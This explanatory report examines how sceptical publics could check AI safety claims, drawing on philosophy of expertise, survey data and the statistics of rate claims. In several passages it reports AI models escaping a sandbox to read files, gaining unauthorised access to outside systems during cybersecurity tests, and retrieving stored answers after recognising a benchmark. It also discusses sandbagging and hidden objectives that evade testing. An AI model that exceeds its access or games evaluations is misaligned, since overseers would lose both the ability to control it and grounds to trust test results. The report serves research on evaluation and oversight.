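# Making AI safety claims checkable by people who distrust both AI companies and governments

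## What it means to check a claim without trusting the person who makes it

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish safety claims about them, usually in a system card, a long technical document released with a new model. Several governments run institutes that test some of the same models and publish their own findings. People who distrust both need another way to check the claims. Researchers in AI governance and computer security have worked on methods for this, drawing on an older discussion in philosophy about when it makes sense to believe an expert.

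A September 2026 statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows the difficulty. Anthropic reported that unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 had occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model). Its monitoring had found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and no long-range strategic deception. The company also disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside.

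A reader who trusts neither Anthropic nor any government can do very little with the 0.01% figure, because Anthropic chose which completions to monitor and what to count as unwanted, and it holds the records. Repeating the count from outside would take a lot of work. If the true rate were exactly 0.01%, a tester who checked about 30,000 completions would still have a 5% chance of finding no unwanted ones. The completions would also have to resemble the ones Anthropic monitored, which the public cannot see. Most people cannot query the newest version of the model either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

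Specialists run into similar obstacles. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at a Norwegian centre concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in an earlier system card. Some results depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods. Others required very large computing budgets or settings unavailable in the public interface. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic more open than either on some points.

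Government testing is of limited help to this reader. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give the UK's AI Security Institute their new models to test. The institute has since published results for newer models from both, but the companies had some control over its access. Someone who distrusts the government would also have to take the institute's account of its own tests on faith.

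### The basic terms

A safety claim is a statement by a developer or official that an AI system, or the way people build and run it, keeps some harm below a stated level. Anthropic's 0.01% fits this definition well, but many published claims are looser. One of the numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, where misalignment means a tendency to act against what the developer intends. This is an absence claim, a claim that a system lacks some property, and failing to find the property does not prove that the system lacks it.

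Verification means finding out whether a claim is true, which is separate from judging whether the system is good enough. A checker might confirm the 0.01% figure beyond doubt, and a reader might still object that it allows nearly 100 unwanted actions per million completions.

An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what an AI system does or can do. Its result counts as verification only once someone has said which claim it would confirm or refute. In an audit, another party examines a system or company in a structured way, usually with access to non-public information, and states a conclusion. Auditors may run evaluations, but they may also read internal records and interview staff. These definitions are close to those in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular outside audits of the leading companies.

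### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude toward a person or institution, whereas trustworthiness is a quality of that person or institution and concerns what others would be right to rely on them for. Opinion polls about AI companies measure trust.

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust and trustworthiness often don't match. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, which he stole. Parents who distrusted the MMR vaccine left their children exposed to measles. Neither more trust nor more suspicion would have helped both groups. As O'Neill put it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim."

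She also narrowed the question to whether a particular claim or promise is reliable, since people seldom need to judge a whole profession or industry. To answer it, they look for evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motive in the matter at hand. A reader can think poorly of AI companies in general and still have good grounds to accept one figure from one of them.

According to O'Neill, audit and other forms of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use. Many systems fail to provide such evidence. Her example is the medical consent form. Even if the doctor is trustworthy, a patient who cannot understand the form learns nothing from it about whether to trust the doctor. A system card that only specialists can read has the same defect. O'Neill also noted that polls had generally shown trust falling over the same decades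 in which accountability grew, and she was astonished at how little research there was into why. This correlation cannot show that checking causes distrust, but it does make it hard to assume that more checking will increase trust.

### The layperson's choice between experts

Hardly anyone who reads a safety claim will test it themselves. Most people lack the skills and equipment, and those who have both lack the time to check everything they rely on. In practice, readers have to decide whom to rely on to check the claim for them.

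Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001). He asked whether a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other, on a subject the novice cannot judge, can have good reasons to believe one over the other without becoming an expert. He examined five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, the experts' interests, and their track records.

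Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot tell whether the technical premises are true. But the novice may notice that one side answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman considered this a reasonable sign of greater expertise, though he warned that a well-coached speaker can fake it. A novice who relies on credentials has to trust whoever awarded them.

Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap does not prove dishonesty, because drug companies might have backed the more promising drugs, but a reader who knew only the sponsor would still have had reason for caution.

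Goldman considered track records perhaps the best evidence available. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. People will be able to check some AI safety claims in the same way, when an incident occurs that a company had called very unlikely. But there is little record to consult for the gravest harms, and companies replace their models within months.

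Agreement among experts is where Goldman's analysis bears most directly on AI, and it has a mathematical form. Let H be the claim, X a source who asserts it, and Y a second source who agrees. By Bayes' theorem, hearing X should multiply the reader's odds on H by the chance that X would assert it if it were true, divided by the chance that X would assert it if it were false. Hearing Y agree should multiply the odds again, by this ratio:

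P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company would call its model safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it is not. A reader who started at even odds should move to about 61% after hearing the company's claim. If an auditor then endorses the claim after reading only the company's own summary, and would have endorsed it 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the reader should stay at 61%. If the endorsement instead comes from an auditor who would endorse 90% of true claims but only 20% of false ones, the reader should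 move to about 88%. Both auditors may be separate from the company, but the second endorsement is stronger evidence because only that auditor had a way to find out that the company was wrong.

David Coady's *When experts disagree* disputes Goldman's view of agreement. Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption. The multiplication above is ordinary probability theory, but how often a follower's agreement adds nothing is still an open question. Other philosophers have raised a more awkward objection: applying Goldman's tests well takes expertise the novice lacks. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

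### Who is left to trust

A useful question about any method of checking is which people, institutions or devices one must still trust after using it. These make up the remaining trust.

If an auditor uses Anthropic's records to recount the unwanted actions behind the 0.01% figure, the reader no longer depends on the company's arithmetic. But the reader must trust that the auditor is competent and honest, and that Anthropic handed over complete records. If an outside group runs its own test instead, the reader doesn't need those records, but must trust the group and trust that the model it tested is the one the company sells. The model may also recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves.

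Checking a claim always requires trusting someone or something, and sceptics differ in what they will trust. A person who distrusts governments may be willing to rely on a university. Two people who distrust each other's institutions may both accept a result that those institutions reached separately, because it would be false only if both institutions erred or colluded.

### What an outsider gets to see

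How much a checker can find out depends heavily on access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels. The last column below shows what the checker must still trust at each level.

| Access | What the outsider can do | What this can bring to light | What still rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
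| Public product only | Use the released model, with safeguards on and usage limits in force | Faults that ordinary users could meet | How the model behaves without safeguards |
| Black-box, before release | Send inputs and see outputs | Dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards, while there is time to act | That the tested model is the one for release |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each word and some internal signals, or retrain the model on chosen data | More precise estimates, and abilities that ordinary questions do not draw out | The same, plus whatever the limited view leaves out |
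| White-box | Inspect the model's weights and internal computations | Hidden behaviour that questions and answers miss entirely | That this model is the deployed one, and how the company runs it |
| Company documents, on top of any level | Read about training data, settings, internal tests and safeguards | Blind spots and selective reporting | That the documents are complete and accurate |

In the strict sense, black-box access means a tester can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. Charnock and colleagues use the term more broadly to include cases where the company shows the model's written reasoning or switches off its safety filters. This extra access matters because, for example, a tester may be unable to tell with the filters on whether a model cannot answer a dangerous question or merely declines to. Even with the filters off, a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the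 possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

Lack of time also limits what checkers can find. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that testers can usually catch only the obvious problems in that time.

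A check that relies on a company's documents can still require trusting the company. When the evaluation group METR tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This is useful context, but a sceptic has no more reason to believe the attestation than to believe the original claim.

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. Deep access could let a careless or malicious evaluator leak trade secrets, or even reconstruct parts of a model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of that risk by letting evaluators work on site, or through an interface that keeps the model on the company's own servers. They draw on published research, discussions with experts, and practice in other industries, so their case that this would work at scale for AI is plausible but unproven.

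### Where the field came from

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. Its lead author then worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors came from universities, research institutes and other companies. AI developers had by then published many sets of ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether anyone followed them. The report notes that airline passengers trust aircraft makers because of the laws, technologies and institutions for ensuring safety, not because of the makers' publicity about it.

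The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely to be true. Its ten recommendations covered institutions, software and hardware. They included outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, secure chips, and public funding for computing power so that academics could check industry's claims. The report acknowledged in a footnote that "not all important claims admit verification."

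Some of that programme is now ordinary practice. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

Five main methods are now in use or under development. In an open evaluation, researchers publish the test so that anyone with access to the model can rerun it. In a third-party audit, outside examiners review non-public information and publish a conclusion. Cryptographic methods let a company prove which model a tester examined and what the result was, without revealing the model. In red-teaming, people look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Company staff can do this, and so can civil-society groups, journalists and members of the public. Finally, outsiders can compare what a company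 has promised in writing with what it has done, often using only public documents.

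## Whom sceptical publics distrust, and whom they say they would believe

Every method of checking shifts trust from the company to someone or something else, so its value depends partly on whom or what the audience will trust. Pollsters have studied this mostly in the United States. They have found wide distrust of both AI companies and the government, and large majorities in favour of independent checks, but far less agreement about who should do the checking.

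### Distrust of companies and of government

The best survey for comparing distrust of government and of companies comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, which questioned 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59% had as little confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

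The figure for government had risen by only five points since 2024, but Democrats had replaced Republicans as the more distrustful party. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who lacked confidence in the government on AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. (Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.) The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many respondents probably had the current administration in mind. If so, people could start or stop believing a government testing institute after each election, even if its tests stayed the same.

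Pew's question about government is mainly about competence, and its question about companies is mainly about conduct. Neither tests whether people would believe a particular statement. Someone who expects nothing useful from Congress might still accept a measurement from a government laboratory, which is the kind of narrow judgement O'Neill recommends.

Polls that focus on the industry show similar or deeper distrust. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45% of US adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% said "not so much", a total of 74%. Only 3% said they had a lot. Quinnipiac asked about leaders and Pew about companies, so the gap between this 74% and Pew's 59% does not show that trust fell over the summer.

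Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. These figures cover businesses in general, most of which use AI without developing it.

Many people also suspect the companies' motives. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults in May 2026, reported in *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities thought that companies promoted AI to gain power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought that companies also wanted to advance science and medicine. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 US adults, conducted on 18 and 19 June, 43% said that the regulations AI companies propose are designed primarily to benefit the companies, 9% said they are designed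 primarily to protect the public, and 33% were unsure.

This kind of suspicion is reasonable by Goldman's standards. It also means a company that picks and pays its own auditor starts at a disadvantage with much of the public, however good the auditor is.

### How many people distrust both

Pew reports the two answers separately, so its totals do not show how many people gave both. They do set limits. If G is the percentage who lack confidence in the government and C the percentage who lack confidence in companies, then:

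G + C − 100 ≤ percentage who lack confidence in both ≤ the smaller of G and C

The lower limit assumes as little overlap as possible between people who distrust companies and people who distrust the government. In 2026, 33% of adults did not express distrust of the government. Even if all of them distrusted companies, they would account for only 33 of the 59 percentage points, so at least 26% of adults distrusted both. The upper limit, 59%, applies if everyone who distrusts companies also distrusts the government. The same calculation gives the limits for each party.

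| Group | Year | Lack confidence in government | Lack confidence in companies | Lack confidence in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2024 | 62% | 59% | 21% to 59% |
| All adults | 2026 | 67% | 59% | 26% to 59% |
| Republicans | 2024 | 70% | 60% | 30% to 60% |
| Republicans | 2026 | 61% | 53% | 14% to 53% |
| Democrats | 2024 | 54% | 59% | 13% to 54% |
| Democrats | 2026 | 74% | 65% | 39% to 65% |

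Sampling error and rounding could move these limits by a few points. The party figures do not narrow the national range, because averaging the two parties' limits gives roughly the same range. The exact share can only be found by counting how each respondent answered both questions.

As a rough estimate, if the two answers were unrelated, about 40% would distrust both (0.67 × 0.59). The true figure is probably higher, because people who distrust one institution tend to distrust the other. Democrats, for example, are now more doubtful than Republicans about both. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) commissioned from YouGov, people who used AI every day for both work and private life trusted every institution on the list more than the general public did. So the sceptical audience is probably between 40% and 60% of American adults.

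Anthropic's survey gives a much higher figure because it includes everyone who did not express trust, even those who answered "don't know" or skipped the question. Having no opinion is different from distrust. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the survey in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 20% said this of the federal government, so at least 65% did not express trust in either. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, which came last among the institutions in the survey.

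People who doubt the government mostly still want it to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, found that 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Among Republicans, 58% said too little. Pew found that 67% doubt the government can regulate AI effectively. If the two surveys describe the same population, at least 35% of adults hold this doubt and also think the government should have done more. This figure is approximate because the surveys were four months apart, but the overlap is too large to come from sampling error.

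### Support for independent checks

Americans strongly favour having someone outside the companies check AI systems, but the size of the majority depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. For instance, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey that let people name more than one group that should test AI systems before release. Independent experts came well ahead of the government (48%) and of each company testing its own systems (37%). The table below compares this result with others.

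| Survey | What the pollster asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Whether to require review of the most powerful systems by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | Support | 89% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether to require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Support | 86% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should conduct safety tests before release | Independent experts | 72% |
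| Anthropic | Whom people trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Independent experts | 43% |
| Anthropic | Which three measures would best ensure that AI benefits humanity | Independent watchdogs with real power | 29% |

Verasight worded its question in a way that makes agreement easy. It mentioned no drawbacks and offered only degrees of support and opposition, so people without a view had to pick a side. But Quinnipiac told respondents that development would be slower and still found 86% in favour, which suggests that people weren't agreeing only because the idea sounds good.

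The 29% comes from a question that let people pick only three measures. More of them chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%). So although independent oversight is widely acceptable, most people did not put it in their top three. Many would apparently rather see companies pay for harm than have someone certify in advance that harm is unlikely.

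Many of the people who distrust both companies and government must support outside review. About 11% of Verasight's respondents opposed it. Even if all of those opponents distrusted both, and the group that distrusts both made up only 26% of adults, the lowest share Pew's figures allow, more than half of the group would still support independent review. If the group is closer to 40% of adults, at least seven in ten would support it. These estimates combine two surveys with different questions, but they rule out the idea that sceptics as a group reject outside checks.

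In Anthropic's survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies, 20% the federal government and 43% independent experts. Between 22% and 57% therefore did not express trust in any of the three, depending on how much the answers overlap. Some of these people have no opinion. For those who distrust all three, replacing a company's word with an expert's would achieve little, and they have the most to gain from checks that rely less on anyone's word.

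### Who counts as independent

None of these surveys defined "independent". A respondent could picture a university laboratory, a non-profit, a consultancy paid by the company, or a panel appointed by Congress. Respondents who agreed may have had one of these in mind while distrusting another.

People agree less when pollsters name particular bodies. Just Capital, a non-profit that studies what the public expects of business, surveyed 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026 about who should monitor AI safety. The most popular choice was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, but only 23% chose it. An industry coalition of AI leaders got 18%, an international board of industry experts 13%, and an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress 11%, while 20% were not sure. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, also by Just Capital, attributes the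 23% to people who use AI every day. That must be a mistake, because 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition, which would make it their top choice instead of the federal agency. The fuller report by Just Capital (2026) gives the 23% without limiting it to daily users. The sample was not random, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the lack of a clear winner.

The list also shows that people can understand oversight loosely, since three of the four named options rely on the industry's own leaders or experts. Daily users of AI were especially likely to favour such bodies, but someone who distrusts AI companies might not consider them independent.

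The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, offered a different set of choices to 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten, and 48% gave it a ten. RAND then asked, about increasingly capable systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or "none of the above".

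"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion or preferring not to answer, but it might equally mean that the respondent distrusted everyone on the list. Their analysis gives some support to each reading. People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to name an institution, which fits the idea that "none of the above" partly reflected lack of interest. But the more importance people attached to monitoring, the more they preferred "none of the above" to private firms, so for them the answer looks more like distrust. The odds of choosing firms over "none of the above" fell by about 9% with each extra point on the ten-point importance scale.

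Among respondents who named an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, which fits the idea that people distrust a body less when another watches it. But managing and operating an AI system is different from checking it. A person might want a multinational partnership to run powerful AI and a small university team to test it, or might trust nobody to run it and still believe a good test.

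Scientists are the obvious candidates for independent experts, and some surveys favour them. Respondents to a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that wants tighter control of advanced AI, put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of AI companies as the bodies to determine how AI develops. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reported trust in independent experts across party lines. Fathom promotes a system in which independent organisations verify AI safety. Both groups therefore had an interest in these results, but that does not make their data wrong, and the results agree with Gallup's and Anthropic's.

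However, a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025 found partisan differences in whether people trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, even though AI was not a polarised issue. A panel made up entirely of academics could therefore persuade one party's voters more than the other's.

### The United Kingdom and other countries

Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure for any country compared in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. A government test report might therefore persuade most people in Singapore but few in the United States.

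People may also trust a foreign regulator more than their own. The same compilation cites a 2025 Pew survey in 25 countries, in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, and 27% for China. People might still not accept a European finding about a particular American model.

The most careful international comparison is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government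 authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This method, called a conjoint design, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

A proposal was about 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety. Who made the rules mattered much less. Government authorities had an advantage of only about three points over technology firms, and it came from China, Germany, the UK and the US. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. In the workplace questions, neither governments nor firms had a clear advantage.

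People chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time and the second 44%, whatever the two contained. Randomisation keeps this bias out of the main results, but the 12-point gap from position on the page is about four times the gap between government and firms, so many respondents cannot have felt strongly about who should write the rules.

The experiment didn't offer people an independent body, so it shows only which of two parties they prefer. Someone could prefer the government and still distrust both. Lundgren and Tallberg separately found no significant association between general support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms. As in the American polls, people seem to want rules whether or not they trust those who would make them.

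The British sample of 2,029 people was among the most supportive of regulation, averaging 5.5 on a seven-point scale. British respondents preferred safety to innovation by one of the widest margins, and favoured governments over firms and international rules over national ones. These results need some caution because about 38% of the British sample failed an attention check that required them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". People with little education were also so scarce that the survey company counted some respondents up to 16 times as heavily as the average. Across the seven countries, the main findings held up when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the inattentive respondents, and when they removed the weights.

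### How the wording moves the answers

Asking people to choose between a company and the government can produce strange results. In June 2026, Verasight asked respondents, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

That 56% comes from a question about a single dispute, so it does not show widespread indifference to who judges AI safety. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Anthropic and the US government were then fighting over the safety of a new model, and most respondents apparently had not followed the story. When Verasight asked about such disputes in general, only 35% were unsure, while 49% said the government should usually have the final say and 15% said companies should.

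That 49% is compatible with Pew's finding that 67% lack confidence in the government on AI. Someone has to decide whether a disputed model goes on sale, and people may prefer an elected government to a company that profits from the sale, even if they don't have much faith in either. They can also want the government to settle a dispute without necessarily believing what it says about the facts.

The word "responsibility" poses a similar problem. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in May 2026, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI, slightly more than the 51% who said this of the federal government. On its own, the 54% figure could equally reflect confidence in the industry or a belief that companies should fix problems they have caused.

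Differences between age groups also depend on the question. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 whether Congress or the technology industry should steer AI, younger voters leaned towards letting the industry monitor itself. In Verasight's survey six months later, adults under 30 were the age group most in favour of giving the government the final say, at 58%. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, and registered voters differ from adults as a whole, but the two results could be cited to support opposite claims about whether young people trust AI companies.

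### Wanting a check and believing its result

People can support a rule without trusting its results. A person may want outside evaluators to review every powerful model but still dismiss a favourable review because the company paid for it or the reviewers once worked there. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported a requirement, but they did not say that a passed review would make them feel safer.

Attitudes to other industries suggest that heavy checking does not guarantee public goodwill. Verasight asked whether various kinds of company do more good or more harm. For AI companies, 27% said more good and 37% more harm. Pharmaceutical companies did better, with 35% saying more good, but 31% still said more harm, despite decades in which medicines have had to be tested and approved by a regulator before sale. The comparison is loose, because people may resent drug companies for their prices and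 still trust that the pills are safe.

Just Capital came closest to asking whether more checking would change people's minds. It found that 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Overall, 55% said that a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, compared with 72% of people who already use AI every day. But these are people's predictions about themselves, made before they had seen an evaluation. Finding out whether a real audit changes what sceptics believe requires an experiment in which some people see the result of a check and others do not.

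## Stating a safety claim so that it can be proved wrong

Nobody can check the claim "our model is safe", because whatever happens, the company can reply that the harm was minor, that the user did something odd, or that an older version was to blame. For outsiders to be able to prove a safety claim wrong, the company has to state in advance which system and version the claim covers, which harm it concerns, under what conditions it applies, how often the harm may occur, and what result would refute it.

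A company that sells a chatbot for health questions could claim that version 4.1, with the safeguards that ordinary users get, recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller in fewer than 0.1% of English conversations about dosage. A university would write the test questions and keep them from the company, and two pharmacists would judge the answers. The company would accept that seven or more dangerous answers in 3,000 conversations prove the claim wrong. This claim is much narrower than "safe", but a sceptic can test it. A sceptic can also see that it leaves out other drugs, other languages and people who set out to get a bad answer.

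Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose a similar form: "The model reliably Φ in context C". Φ stands for a behaviour, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, that a checker can judge on examples it controls. To put a number on "reliably", they propose that the checker or another independent body set a minimum pass mark before testing starts, so that the company can't choose the mark after seeing the score. The company and the checker may agree on a stricter mark but not a looser one, and the checker publishes the result whether the model passes or fails.

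### Five kinds of claim

The evidence that could settle a claim depends on what the claim is about.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model can find serious flaws in common software | One demonstration that others can repeat | Very little, since the testers may not have tried hard enough |
| Rate | The model gives dangerous advice less than 0.1% of the time | Many random trials with few or no failures | Too many failures |
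| Absence | The model has no hidden objective | Thorough searches that find nothing, though they cannot prove it | One confirmed case |
| Procedure | Outsiders test every model before release | Dated records and interviews | One release without a test |
| Identity | The model on sale is the one that evaluators tested | Matching cryptographic records | A mismatch |

A single demonstration can prove that a model has an ability, but safety claims are usually about what a model can't do, which is harder to prove. A tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may have used weak methods, or the model may have underperformed. A model's success on a test can also mislead. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and obtained the stored answers, so its correct answers were not evidence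 of research skill.

### How many trials a rate claim needs

If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. A claim that it is below one in a million would need three million clean trials. For the most serious harms, testers can rarely run enough realistic trials, so the company has to argue from other evidence.

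A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need roughly 475 trials to support "below 1%". Refuting a claim takes more than one failure. If the painkiller chatbot's true rate were exactly 0.1%, 3,000 conversations would produce three dangerous answers on average, and would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time. Zero dangerous answers would therefore support the company's claim, and seven or more would count heavily against it. One to six would be inconclusive, and the testers would need a new, larger sample.

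The formula assumes that the testers fix the number of trials beforehand and report every run. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. A company that ran ten batches of 300 would have a 40% chance of getting at least one batch without a failure to publish.

The trials must also be independent. Asking 30 questions 100 times each gives 3,000 trials, but they are no more informative than 30 if the model always answers a given question the same way, and the bound is then close to 10%. Judging errors also weaken the result. If the pharmacists overlooked half of the dangerous answers, finding none in 3,000 trials would support only "below 0.2%".

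Even a perfect test covers only conversations like those in the sample. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A random sample of 3,000 would have about a 74% chance of containing no such conversation, yet anyone who discovered the phrase could cause the failure every time.

A very large search can have the same defect. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the gap while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million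 transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A 3/n calculation based on the first scan would not have revealed that transcripts were missing.

### Why passing tests cannot prove an absence

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests, which measure only what a model does, are often good enough for claims about bias, robustness and narrow abilities. But they say these tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during every test produces the same results as a model without one.

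A clean record would then add no evidence, just as the followers in Goldman's example add none by agreeing with their guru. More tests would not help, because a model that perfectly conceals its objective would pass them all.

A safety claim provides only "fragile assurance" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence offered does not support the conclusion. Such a claim may still be true. Anthropic's figure of 0.01% for unwanted actions is fragile in the first way because outsiders cannot repeat the count. A perfect score on a public honesty test would be fragile in the second way if a company offered it as proof that its model never deceives.

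Their table matches claims with evidence:

| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Is evidence from inside the model necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within set limits | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain ability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

Settling the last two claims may require examining a model's internals, but Seth and Sankarapu think the methods for doing this are too immature to be enough on their own. They also compared 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and found that most called for assurances that outside checkers lacked the access to verify. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, did best because tests can settle most of the claims it covers. The comparison is rough because they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and relied on their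 own judgement for some of the coding.

Strictly, the argument holds only for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would pass the tests 80% of the time, and a model without one 99% of the time, a pass should lower the reader's estimate to about 8%. A pass is then weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective. The strength of that evidence depends on whether models can recognise tests and whether they behave differently when they do.

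### Evaluation awareness in current models

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones, using a collection of 746. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

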